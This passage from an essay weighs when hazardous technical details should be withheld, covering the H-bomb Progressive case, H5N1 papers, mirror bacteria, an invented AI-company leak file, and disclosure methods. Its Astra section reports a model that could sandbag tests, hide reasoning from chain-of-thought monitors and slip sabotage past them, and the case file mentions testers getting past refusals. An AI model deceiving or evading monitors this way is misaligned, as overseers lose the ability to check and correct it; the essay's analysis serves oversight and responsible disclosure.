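The comparison of mistakes is less convincing than the argument about public debate, because it gives little weight to probability. If one possible mistake is thermonuclear annihilation, the comparison will favor withholding almost any technical writing about weapons, however little it adds to the risk.

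The magazine's main defence was that Morland's facts came from open sources. Theodore Postol, who worked at the government's Argonne National Laboratory, swore that any competent physicist could derive the design from an encyclopaedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. According to an affidavit excerpted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the basic secret took up only eleven lines of the manuscript. But Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had also worked on the bomb, swore for the government that the public literature did not reveal the design. Warren sided with Bethe, writing that even where individual facts were public, Morland had needed skill to recognise the relevant ones and fit them together.

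There was evidence for both views. George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had for many years challenged his graduate students to produce a workable hydrogen bomb design, and none had succeeded. About 26 years after the first American test, only five countries had hydrogen bombs. Yet Morland had found the design in months, although someone he interviewed may have accidentally given him a classified hint.

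The lawsuit then helped expose the secret. To show that the article was dangerous, officials had to tell the court that it was substantially correct. In April a group of Argonne scientists complained to Senator John Glenn that the government's affidavits had revealed this, and that nobody could have deduced it from unclassified information. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but The Daily Californian, a student newspaper in Berkeley, printed it in June.

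Meanwhile Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, had worked out a design from public sources without seeing Morland's. It was not as good, but he described it in a letter to another senator and sent copies to newspapers. The Madison Press Connection published the letter on 16 September. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*, the government dropped its case the next day, by which time The Progressive had spent $150,000 on lawyers. The magazine ran Morland's article in November.

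The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his blog Restricted Data (2015), thinks the government used Hansen's letter as an excuse to drop the case before an appeal court could rule against it. He adds that Morland's article became the standard public account of how the bomb works, apparently because the government's interest in the case had validated it. If officials had ignored the article, readers would have had much less reason to prefer it to the conflicting versions in encyclopaedias.

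The government's reaction gave the editors another way to prove Morland's claim about secrecy, without the eleven lines. By late March they could have reported that an amateur had found the secret in six months, and that three cabinet secretaries had sworn he was a danger to national security. But leaving the lines out would have meant accepting the government's power to censor a citizen's own work, which the editors wanted to challenge in court. Readers also could not have judged whether the secret had been worth keeping. Even Ellsberg told Morland he thought nuclear weapon designs should stay secret.

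In a later revision of his 1999 essay, Morland pointed out that 24 years after the case, there were still five countries acknowledged to have hydrogen bombs. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who had at first told him that millions would suffer, came to think that publication had helped by taking the glamour out of bomb design. Neither observation proves that the article was harmless. As Warren had said, few countries had the industry to make use of it, so there would have been little proliferation to see whether or not the article was harmful.

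### The bird flu papers

Before granting the injunction, Warren had offered both sides a panel of five mediators, including weapons scientists and media representatives, to work through the disputed passages. The parties did not take up the offer. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested settling out of court. It warned Warren that genetic engineering might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish but that the public would urgently need to discuss.

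Something close to this happened in 2011. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin separately altered H5N1, a bird flu virus that can kill people, so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets as a stand-in for humans when studying how flu spreads. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

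The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that could be misused, reviewed both papers that autumn. It thought the central finding was important, because until then nobody had known whether H5N1 could evolve to spread among mammals. But it feared that others could use the details to make such a virus. The board advised the journals to publish the findings without the details that would allow direct misuse. *US Biosecurity Board Revises Stance on Mutant-Flu Studies* (Butler and Ledford, 2012) reports another concern, that full publication would draw more laboratories into the work and make an accidental release more likely.

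In March 2012 the board reversed itself, after the two teams had presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting and revised their papers, and the board had heard a classified security briefing. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), its members voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

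The majority gave two main reasons. They no longer thought the papers would help anyone cause harm in the near term, because the viruses described did not seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They had also seen new evidence that knowing the mutations might help health officials recognise a threatening strain in birds or other animals. Kawaoka told Scientific American, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that he believed a better understanding of these public-health uses had influenced the decision.

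The six dissenters read the same revised paper by Fouchier and concluded that it could immediately be used for harm. They thought his altered virus did spread through the air and seemed as dangerous as the original strain. They also doubted the benefits of publishing. Viruses in nature might evolve differently from those in the laboratory, so health officials who concentrated on the published mutations could miss more important ones. The dissenters also thought existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

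So the members disagreed about what the virus could do, as well as about how to weigh risks and benefits. They were specialists who had read the papers and questioned the scientists in person. Someone deciding alone whether a technical passage is hazardous has good reason to be less confident than any of them.

Both factions agreed that the government lacked a workable system for giving sensitive findings to the researchers and health officials who had a legitimate need for them while keeping them from everyone else. The board called the need for such a system urgent and acknowledged that building one raised complicated legal questions. Without one, cutting the methods from the papers would also have kept them from health officials in countries where H5N1 was circulating. The majority feared that these countries would think the United States was hoarding useful information, and might cooperate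 less in preparing for a pandemic.

The board reversed its position without deciding that details of this kind are safe to publish. It advised that Fouchier's paper still leave out any further information that would help someone make a virus both highly dangerous and transmissible through the air, and it expected that researchers would soon produce findings too risky to share widely. Some of the members who voted to publish might have preferred a restricted release if one had been possible.

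Redaction would also have hidden less than it seemed to. Both teams had used well-known techniques. By the end of January 2012, the National Institutes of Health, the World Health Organization and the board had issued public statements about the research, according to the National Academies' *Official Statements*. A capable laboratory already knew the experiment was possible, and Bostrom would call that knowledge an idea hazard. *Nature* and *Science* published the papers that May and June, according to CIDRAP's *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research*.

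### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria, which nobody had made, whereas the influenza researchers had already made their viruses when that argument began. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread and cause irreversible harm. Two of the signatories, David Relman and Kevin Esvelt, later withheld parts of their chatbot transcripts.

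Most of the group of 38 were sceptical about the danger at first, and some had hoped to create mirror life themselves. Kate Adamala, a biochemist at the University of Minnesota, had taken preliminary steps towards a mirror cell before conversations with biosecurity experts alarmed her and her colleagues, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*.

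The group explained its decision to go public in the accompanying *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria*. The scientists conceded that their warning would draw attention to a potentially destructive technology, and that publicity is not always the best response to a threat. They accepted this risk because well-meaning researchers were already working towards mirror life and would probably create it eventually if nobody objected, and because an accident could then do irreversible harm.

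They also thought that attackers would gain little from the report in the near term. Making a mirror bacterium within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists, a large budget and specialised supplies. A malicious group could hardly manage this without unwitting help from funders and researchers, and a public warning would make such help much less likely.

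This is a good argument for speaking early, but it gets weaker with time because the report will still be available when the technical barriers are lower. The scientists expected these barriers to erode and proposed maintaining them by leaving some key components undeveloped and monitoring purchases of critical materials. Whether the warning was safe therefore depends partly on whether others follow this advice over the coming decades.

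Besides its article in *Science*, the group released a technical report of about 300 pages on feasibility and risks. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that the words "may" and "possible" appear in the report hundreds of times, and that nobody knows how such an organism would spread. Given this uncertainty, a short statement asking biologists to abandon a promising field would probably have persuaded few of them. The full analysis let other specialists look for mistakes, and the group invited them to do so.

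The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, and that funders refuse to support attempts. They did not ask for new limits on most research into mirror molecules, which may lead to useful medicines. Some of them helped found the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that supports work on the risk.

In October 2025 scientists, ethicists and congressional staff met in Washington to discuss mirror life. According to the Centre for Global Science and Epistemic Justice's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), they concentrated on how rules and public discussion could develop alongside the science instead of debating whether the work should ever happen. That position is milder than the 38 scientists' position. In June 2026 Cara's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* reported that some scientists were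 pushing for a ban or at least heavy restrictions. A month later Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* found that mirror life, though still hypothetical, was proving harder to prevent than one might expect.

*No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that some scientists doubt anyone could make a mirror organism soon, but work on defences has begun. The 2024 article suggested research on ways to detect mirror bacteria, and *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) reported that scientists may now be able to detect them. None of these accounts describes anyone whom the warning inspired to attempt an attack. However, such a person would have no reason to say so, and only two years have passed since the warning, when the technology was at least a decade away.

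### When withholding works

Whether to withhold a technical detail depends on how easily others could rediscover it, whether the people who would defend against the danger need it, and whether anyone will believe the warning without it.

A detail that others will soon find for themselves is hardly worth great effort to protect. Hansen reached a hydrogen bomb design within months of the injunction, so the court's order delayed publication of the basic idea by about half a year. It is difficult to estimate in advance how soon others will find a detail, as the failures of Rathjens's students suggest. Attempts to keep a secret can also reveal it. Someone choosing among several plausible designs learns a lot from an official who objects to one of them. An AI company could likewise confirm that a particular prompt worked by demanding its removal from a news story.

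Even a short delay can help if someone uses it. A software company can repair a flaw in a few weeks, and health officials can stockpile vaccines in a few years. Warren valued delay for its own sake, but he did not say what the government would do with the extra time.

Defenders needed very different things in the three cases. Knowing how a hydrogen bomb works doesn't help a citizen survive one, and the government's weapons laboratories already had the design. With H5N1, most of the board believed that health officials around the world could use the mutation data. The biologists who could prevent mirror life by not building it were scattered across many countries, and some were still students, so no private briefing could have reached them all. They needed to understand the danger but didn't need a recipe. An AI company can usually fix its own model without any publication, but other companies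 whose models have the same weakness may not find out unless someone tells them.

The strongest argument for disclosing details is that people may not believe a warning without them, but this argument is sometimes used too freely. Nobody doubted in 1979 that hydrogen bombs were dangerous. A redacted influenza paper would probably have convinced most readers too, because a government board and the journals had seen the full version. The mirror-life group did face disbelief, at first even from its own members, and overcame some of it by publishing its reasoning. The group was also more credible because several of its scientists were giving up work they had wanted to do. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, two researchers describe being excited about developing mirror life before they changed their minds. Even readers who cannot follow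 the immunology can see that these scientists had little to gain from exaggerating.

Withholding a detail is easiest to justify when it would be hard to rediscover, defenders can do without it, and trustworthy people can vouch for the claim. The hardest decisions involve details that defenders need and attackers could not easily find, because withholding them from attackers would also leave defenders unprepared. In 2012 the biosecurity board asked the government for a way to share such details selectively, and researchers have since tried this approach for some results from AI protein design. Selective sharing works only if someone can identify the defenders in advance and trust them to keep the details to themselves.

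## Which kinds of AI evidence add to the risk when published?

Morland, the influenza researchers and the mirror-life group each had to decide how much of a technical text to publish. An AI insider is more likely to have a mix of records, including some that a newspaper could safely print in full and others that would be dangerous for anyone else to have.

### An invented case file

In a fictional case, a company called Larkfield has promised not to release any model that could seriously help a person without scientific training to make a biological weapon. In March, its testers find that a new model could give such help. Larkfield releases the model nine days later, before the tests have ended.

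An employee who wants the public to know about an AI model's dangers has eight items: an email ordering the model's release, a table of test scores, the assessors' report, a transcript of the model giving dangerous help, the elicitation method that produced the transcript, a note on the training change that made the model more capable, the test questions and the code that runs them, and the model's weights.

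Nobody can take back hazardous evidence once strangers have copied it, as WikiLeaks found with its file of diplomatic cables. But it is sometimes possible to repair the damage, for example by fixing a safeguard or writing a new test.

In the email, the head of product sets the launch for Friday and says the assessors can finish afterwards. This shows who made the decision and what they knew. A rival would learn almost nothing from the email, but a criminal would learn that the model may be badly guarded, so there is some reason to give Larkfield a few days to tighten its safeguards before publishing it. Larkfield could deny a paraphrase more easily than the original, so the employee should keep the wording and remove only the names of junior staff and internal systems.

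The table shows that the model scored 74 per cent on questions about biological weapons, against a threshold of 60, and breaks the result down into a dozen tasks. A criminal could use the breakdown to learn which stages of the work the model is good at. Readers don't need the breakdown to see that the model crossed the threshold. But the score means little unless they know how human experts scored on the same questions and whether the testers had switched off the model's refusals.

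The assessors, two outside biologists, conclude that Larkfield should delay the release. Their report is more useful to the public than the scores because it explains what the scores mean. But it also quotes the model's answers and describes how the testers got them, so publishing it in full would reveal much of the transcript and the method. The employee could publish the conclusions and the general reasoning instead. One of the biologists doubts that an amateur could do the laboratory work even with the model's help. Leaving out that doubt would make the published account more alarming than the report without making anyone safer.

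The transcript contains three pages of instructions. Most newspaper readers can't tell whether the instructions are accurate, so printing them would mainly inform the few people who could use them. Even with the answers blacked out, the questions show what to ask and in what order. Even if Larkfield stops its model from giving the same answers again, it can't delete the copies people have saved. It would be much safer to publish an expert's description of what the model helped with and how good the help was.

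Ordinary readers don't need the elicitation method, but they should know how hard it was to find. If one tester with no special tools got past the safeguards in an afternoon, many other people could too. A criminal could use a published method on the live model immediately. Publication is much less dangerous once Larkfield has blocked the method on its own servers, which it can do, unless the method also works on other companies' models or on models whose weights anyone can download. The employee could publish how much time and skill the method took and give the details privately to the affected developers.

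The training note records that the model's scores jumped after engineers changed one step in its training. The note would be most useful to a rival, who might need only a one-line summary to copy the change. Safety researchers elsewhere would also want to know what to avoid. Larkfield can drop the change from its next model, but rivals who had learned of it could still use it. The public could learn that a deliberate change had raised the danger, and that managers knew, without learning what the change was.

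Publishing a test's questions and code could let other researchers check whether the test was any good. But questions about weapons show which problems an attacker has to solve, and the answer key gives the solutions. Publication also makes the test less useful. Companies collect training data from the internet, so later models may have seen the questions, and a high score will no longer show that a model can solve new problems. The assessors can write replacements, at some expense. A few harmless sample questions, with an account of who wrote and checked the full set, would be enough for most readers.

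Publishing the weights would let a few specialists check almost every technical claim in the file, but ordinary readers would have no use for them. Anyone who copied the weights could keep the model permanently and remove its refusals, and a rival would get Larkfield's product for free. Outside experts can investigate all of the accusations without publication of the weights by testing the model on computers that Larkfield or a trusted third party controls.

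The table below ranks the items roughly from least to most dangerous. A transcript helps with one task, but an elicitation method may help with many, and someone who has the weights doesn't need the method. The training note is the hardest to rank because it is little use to most criminals but could make several companies' models more dangerous.

| Item | What the public learns | What a criminal or rival gains | Can anyone repair the damage? | Safer substitute |
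|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Who ordered the release and what they knew | A hint that the safeguards are weak | Mostly, by strengthening the safeguards | The original without junior names or system names |
| Test scores | Whether the model crossed the threshold | A guide to the tasks it does best | Partly, by restricting those tasks | Overall score, threshold and experts' score |
| Assessors' report | What the scores mean and how sure the experts are | Quoted answers and methods | Partly | Conclusions, general reasoning and any dissent |
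| Test questions and code | Whether the test was sound | A list of problems to solve, perhaps with answers | Partly, by writing a new test | Harmless samples and an account of how experts checked the set |
| Training note | Why the model became dangerous | A way for rivals to build the same capability | No | The measured effect, without the cause |
| Transcript | What dangerous help looks like | Instructions, and an order in which to ask for them | No, if the instructions work | An expert's description |
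| Elicitation method | How the safeguards failed | Dangerous help from the live model | On the company's servers, but not on copies elsewhere | The time and skill it took |
| Weights | Almost nothing directly | The whole model, without its safeguards | No | Supervised testing |

The email, the overall score and the assessors' conclusions are enough to show that Larkfield knowingly broke its promise. The other items mostly help prove that the model is dangerous.

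### When one sentence is enough

Most of the substitutes replace a detailed record with a short statement. This doesn't help if the short statement is itself hazardous. GCHQ, for example, believed it would be hazardous to disclose even that its code-breaking capability existed.

The risk from a short statement depends on how specific it is. "AI models can help amateurs with biological weapons" gives a criminal nothing that newspapers haven't already printed. "Larkfield's newest model can do this" identifies one product. Naming the stage of the work at which the model excels would save the criminal some time, and naming the training change would show rival engineers which experiment to run. The public needs to know which product it is to judge whether Larkfield broke its promise, but doesn't need to know the stage or the training change.

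The danger of publishing also depends on how expensive it would be for others to find out independently. A criminal can try a public chatbot cheaply, so a news report of its capabilities saves them little. A developer considering a new training method may have to spend a lot of money and computing power on an experiment that could fail. News that a competitor has made the method work removes much of that risk, even without details. Bare statements that something is possible are therefore probably a bigger problem when the likely imitators are other AI companies.

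### The Astra report

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that had improved Astra's performance would also make the model reveal less of its thinking. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, writes that the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. The source called the technique "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer.

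A standard language model passes text through a stack of layers to produce the next word or piece of a word. Each pass allows only a limited amount of calculation, so to solve a hard problem, the model writes down intermediate steps and reads them back. Researchers call this text its chain of thought, and companies monitor it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that in standard models, long chains of reasoning have to pass through this readable text.

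A looped transformer runs text through some of its layers more than once before it writes anything. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model released in July 2026 that runs text through the same 22 layers twice. This takes about as much calculation as 44 separate layers, but the model stores only half as many. The extra calculation happens between one written word and the next, where nobody can read it.

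Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, said that if the report about Astra was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, noted that investigators had relied on the models' written reasoning to work out how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Several experts worried more about other companies copying and extending the design than about Astra itself.

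Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded within hours. The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reproduces his statement, in which he said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said that the depth of Astra's computation, roughly how many calculations it performs in sequence before writing something, was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. He did not deny that Astra used loops. He agreed that monitoring was getting harder, but for reasons that did not depend on changes to the architecture. The Information had reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible, but many of those alarmed overlooked this.

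When Astra came out on 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security restrictions. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reports that OpenAI disputed The Information's report and said it had not intended Astra to write out less of its reasoning.

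The critics were therefore right that Astra was harder to monitor, but loops may not have been the reason. Raschka thought Astra very likely used loops, although OpenAI had not confirmed it. He suggested that Astra might write less simply because it makes fewer mistakes, as more capable models often do.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki co-wrote, found several causes of declining monitorability. Models that predict text better can reason more without writing anything down, and some architectural changes also allow this. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes. These findings support both Pachocki's view that monitoring would get harder even without new designs and the critics' view that the design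 matters.

### Could the warning have left out the technique?

OpenAI's safety overview gave much the same warning without naming any design. For most readers it was also a better warning, because it reported test results rather than what a technique might cause. An insider with those results could have said before the release that Astra was harder to monitor and that the company knew it.

However, The Information's source may not have had the test results, and outsiders could not run their own tests until Astra was public. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes Greenblatt as observing that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics problems without writing out any of its reasoning.

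Another option would have been to give a number without describing the technique. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a measure called "opaque serial depth", the longest sequence of calculations a model can carry out without passing through something people can read. Redwood Research has proposed a way to calculate it. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 was a rough version of such a figure. The measure gives some indication of how much reasoning a model could hide, whether the depth comes from loops or extra layers.

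But Greenblatt noticed that Pachocki's figure didn't account for a possible later increase in the number of loops. OpenAI might be able to keep a looped model's loop count low for now and raise it later with little or no further training. Researchers had already run one experimental model with as many as 64 loops. Greenblatt could raise this concern because he knew which technique OpenAI was said to be using. The source could have said only that the design had a setting that might allow far more hidden reasoning in future, but a specialist would probably have guessed the technique from that. In a separate proposal, Redwood Research asks companies to report the depth and to disclose enough about their architectures for outside scientists to judge how much hidden reasoning they allow.

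Naming the technique did not reveal how it works. A 2018 paper on "Universal Transformers" had already described the basic idea, and anyone could download models that used it. flyingpenguin's *OpenAI Astra "Secret Technique" Actually a Decade Old* makes the same point against calling it a secret. People had also publicly speculated that Anthropic's Mythos used loops, and Tech Newsday's *Open-source project proposes loop-based architecture for Anthropic's Claude Mythos* describes an attempt to build a model on that assumption.

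Rivals may also have learned that OpenAI thought loops were worth using in its best model. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the largest looped model in the published research had 20 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and it was unclear whether leading companies' models would face the same trade-offs. The Information's report suggested that looping was worthwhile even for those models.

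The more computing power a rival expected to save, the more this would tempt it. Raschka cites an estimate from a September 2026 paper that looped models needed about 7 to 18 per cent less computing power to train to the same standard. Kahn reported savings of 50 to 90 per cent, and wrote that a looped model's only readable output is its final answer. Raschka explains that such a model can still write out its reasoning, and OpenAI was monitoring Astra's reasoning. A rival who believed Kahn's account would have had more reason to copy OpenAI than one who understood the technique, so Pachocki had some grounds to fear confused reporting. But OpenAI did little to clear up the confusion. When Hashim's publication, Transformer, asked for more detail, the company referred it back to Pachocki's post.

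Pachocki and his critics both feared a race, but he blamed the reporting and they blamed OpenAI for adopting the technique. It would be hard to show that the article started a race, since other companies seem to have already been changing how their models reason. One of The Information's own newsletters was headlined *New Reasoning Strategies Sweep Through OpenAI, Other Developers*.

On balance, naming the technique seems defensible. The general public didn't need the name, but specialists used it to ask better questions, and competitors already knew the method. If OpenAI had invented an unpublished technique that made models cheaper and harder to monitor, the case for leaving it out would have been much stronger. The source could then have told the public about the effect and explained the design only to people able to assess it.

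### Fragments and reconstruction

Pachocki's reassurance also gave outsiders a clue about how Astra works. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* combined his figure with published research to guess that Astra passes text through its looped layers three or four times. The guess may be wrong, but it shows how people can use a harmless-looking statement to estimate something a company has not disclosed.

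The same could happen with the Larkfield file. Suppose the email mentions "the January run", the table lists scores by month and shows a jump in February, and an old job advertisement is for a specialist in one unusual kind of training. A reader couldn't identify the training change from any one of these, but might from all three. An editor who checked each document separately would probably approve them all. To catch the problem, someone has to read the whole set alongside whatever the company and earlier leakers have made public. Leaving out exact dates and narrow categories that readers don't need also helps.

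This precaution can't be complete, because nobody knows all the information other people already have, such as the television footage that helped Libroot. But taken too far, the argument would justify withholding everything, since any fact might be the one somebody still needs. If a company objects to publishing a harmless-looking detail, its objection deserves little weight unless it can explain, at least to a trusted reviewer, what someone could infer from the detail and what else they would need to know.

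AI models make it easier to fill in what an editor has removed, because they can search a large technical literature quickly. One of Anthropic's models, for example, summarised the research on loops for the essay on Astra. The reconstruction doesn't have to match the original, since someone can replace a missing step with a different one that works.

The added risk is probably most serious for evidence about software flaws. OpenAI's tests put Astra at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. A redacted incident report that named the affected product and the type of flaw would make that search much easier. OpenAI has safeguards against this use, but an attacker might get past them or use another model. Waiting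 to publish until the manufacturer has fixed the flaw would be safer than relying on careful paraphrase.

Redaction may stay effective for longer in biology than in software. A model can suggest what the missing details are, but someone usually needs a laboratory, materials and skill to test the suggestion. With software, a model can often run its own attempts and correct them.

An editor could test a redaction by asking a capable model to restore the missing passage and having an expert compare the result with the original. The editor should do this on a secure computer, since pasting the document into a public chatbot would share it with the chatbot's operator. The editor should also ask the model for the same information without showing it the document. If the model does equally well both times, the published text adds little to the risk. If it succeeds only with the document, the remaining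 text reveals too much and more should be cut. A failure is weaker evidence than a success, because a later model may succeed with the same text.

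## How can a dangerous capability be proved without revealing the method?

Cutting the dangerous passages from a document makes it safer to publish but gives readers less reason to believe it. Biologists, security researchers and cryptographers have the same problem, and they have found several ways to support a claim while withholding the hazardous part. One takes a few seconds on a laptop, while others need help from a company, journal or government agency that people already trust.

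### Summary results and harmless substitutes

The simplest approach is to report the result of a test without publishing what the test produced. Conference organisers asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to search for new medicines, to give a talk on how people might misuse such tools. Its researchers reversed their software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It came up with 40,000 in under six hours, according to Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022).

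Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues (2022) described the experiment in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* but withheld the structures of the new molecules, which are a data hazard in Bostrom's terms. They did reveal that they had reversed the software, which Bostrom would call an idea hazard, because the warning would have made little sense otherwise.

The experiment shows that drug-design software can quickly propose thousands of substances that a computer predicts to be toxic. Nobody made the molecules, so it does not show that they would work as poisons or that anyone could produce them. It was still persuasive, partly because other chemists with similar software could repeat it, but someone who wanted to cause harm could repeat it too.

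Testing a model on a harmless substitute task gives readers more to check. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues wanted to show that Anthropic's new model could find and exploit software flaws. The model had found thousands, but developers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of them, so publishing the details could have helped attackers. The researchers therefore also tested it on flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits 181 times, while an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

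These substitutes were imperfect. The Firefox tests left out the browser's sandbox, a protection that a real attacker would also have to bypass. In a few tests on known Linux flaws, the model referred to explanations that were already published, so it was partly remembering rather than discovering. A harmless task may also be easier than the dangerous one it replaces, or the model may refuse the dangerous one.

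A lone insider can publish a summary, but readers have to trust that it is accurate. A substitute task is more convincing if outsiders can run it themselves, but they need the company's help to run it on an unreleased model.

### Managed access

Approved specialists can examine evidence that is too dangerous to publish but can't be adequately summarised. A group led by Microsoft researchers tried this with evidence of a weakness in the screening of DNA orders.

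*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls DNA synthesis a key choke point because it is where digital designs become physical material. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check for genes of dangerous proteins by comparing each order with known threats. But AI design tools can rewrite a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar, though the protein may still work the same way.

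Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether such rewritten proteins would get past the screening. According to heise online's *Study*, they used an open-source AI tool to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, and thousands got through.

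The researchers kept the weakness confidential while they worked with the screening providers to fix it. They published the study in *Science* in October 2025, once updated software was in use. The updated tools caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences, according to the engineering news site GlobalSpec.

Publishing all the variants would have shown attackers which ones still evaded screening, but other screening companies needed the data to test their own software. So the researchers divided the data and methods into tiers by how hazardous they were. They deposited the restricted tiers with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit that checks who is asking and why before it grants access.

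Approved specialists can check almost everything about the computer tests, but not whether the redesigned proteins would be harmful, because the researchers predicted this by computer and did not make the proteins. The public has to trust both the specialists and the organisation that chose them.

A lone insider could not run such a system, which needs secure storage, staff to vet applicants and enforceable agreements. They would have to bring the evidence to an institution that already has these. A company can also manage access to the model itself. Anthropic at first gave access to Mythos Preview only to selected partners and open-source developers, who could confirm its abilities while using it to fix their own software.

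### Announcing a flaw before explaining it

Developers can usually repair a software flaw, so its details need to stay secret only for a while. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws in widely used products, gives a manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the manufacturer fixes it in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing, so that people can install the update.

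In July 2025, Project Zero announced a trial in which it would also tell the public about each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the manufacturer (Willis, 2025). Each notice names the manufacturer and product, and gives the date of the report and the date the 90 days run out. One entry on Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page lists a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks, reported on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027. The trial was still running in November 2026.

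The early notice is mainly for companies that build other firms' components into their own products. A chip-maker may fix a flaw months before phone manufacturers pass the fix on to their customers, and with the notice, those manufacturers know to start asking about it. Willis called it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", because the team withholds any technical details that would help someone find the flaw.

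In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), Bruce Schneier expressed mixed feelings about the change. A notice that names the product tells attackers where to look, though the product is often so large that this helps them little. The notice also leaves out how serious the flaw is, so customers can't tell whether to worry.

At first, an early notice proves only that Project Zero says it has found something. The deadline for publishing details makes the claim more credible, because people would notice if the team invented flaws and the details never appeared. An unknown insider has no track record, but could still set a deadline and meet it.

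This approach suits dangers that someone can remove before the deadline. Accurate instructions for making a pathogen will be just as dangerous in 90 days, so announcing a release date would threaten people instead of protecting them.

### Cryptographic commitments

Someone who withholds a document may later be accused of writing it after the event. A cryptographic commitment can rule this out without revealing the document in the meantime.

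One approach uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code called a hash. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different hash. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the file, or to find two different files with the same hash.

Suppose an employee of Larkfield, the company in the invented case file, wants to commit to a document *d* that contains only the sentence "The model scored 74 per cent."

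1. The employee's computer picks a long random number, *r*.
2. It puts *r* in front of *d* and calculates the hash of the two together, *c* = H(*r*, *d*).
3. The employee publishes *c* somewhere that other people will see and keep a copy. Nobody can learn the score from it.
4. Months later, the employee publishes *r* and *d*. Anyone can calculate H(*r*, *d*) and check that it equals *c*.

The random number, *r*, prevents guessing. Without it, someone who suspected the wording could calculate the hash for every whole-number score from 0 to 100 and find the match in at most 101 attempts. If *r* is 256 bits long, they would also have to guess which of about 10⁷⁷ numbers the employee used.

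If the check succeeds, the document must have existed by the time *c* appeared, but it may still be false. An employee could commit to a forged memo as easily as to a real one, and the hash doesn't show who wrote the memo.

Anthropic used this technique for flaws that Mythos Preview had found and developers had not yet patched. One was in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps different customers' programs apart on a shared computer. Carlini and colleagues described in general terms what an attacker could do with the flaw, but instead of naming the product, they published a hash of the hidden document. They promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. In a footnote, they conceded that a hash proves nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty".

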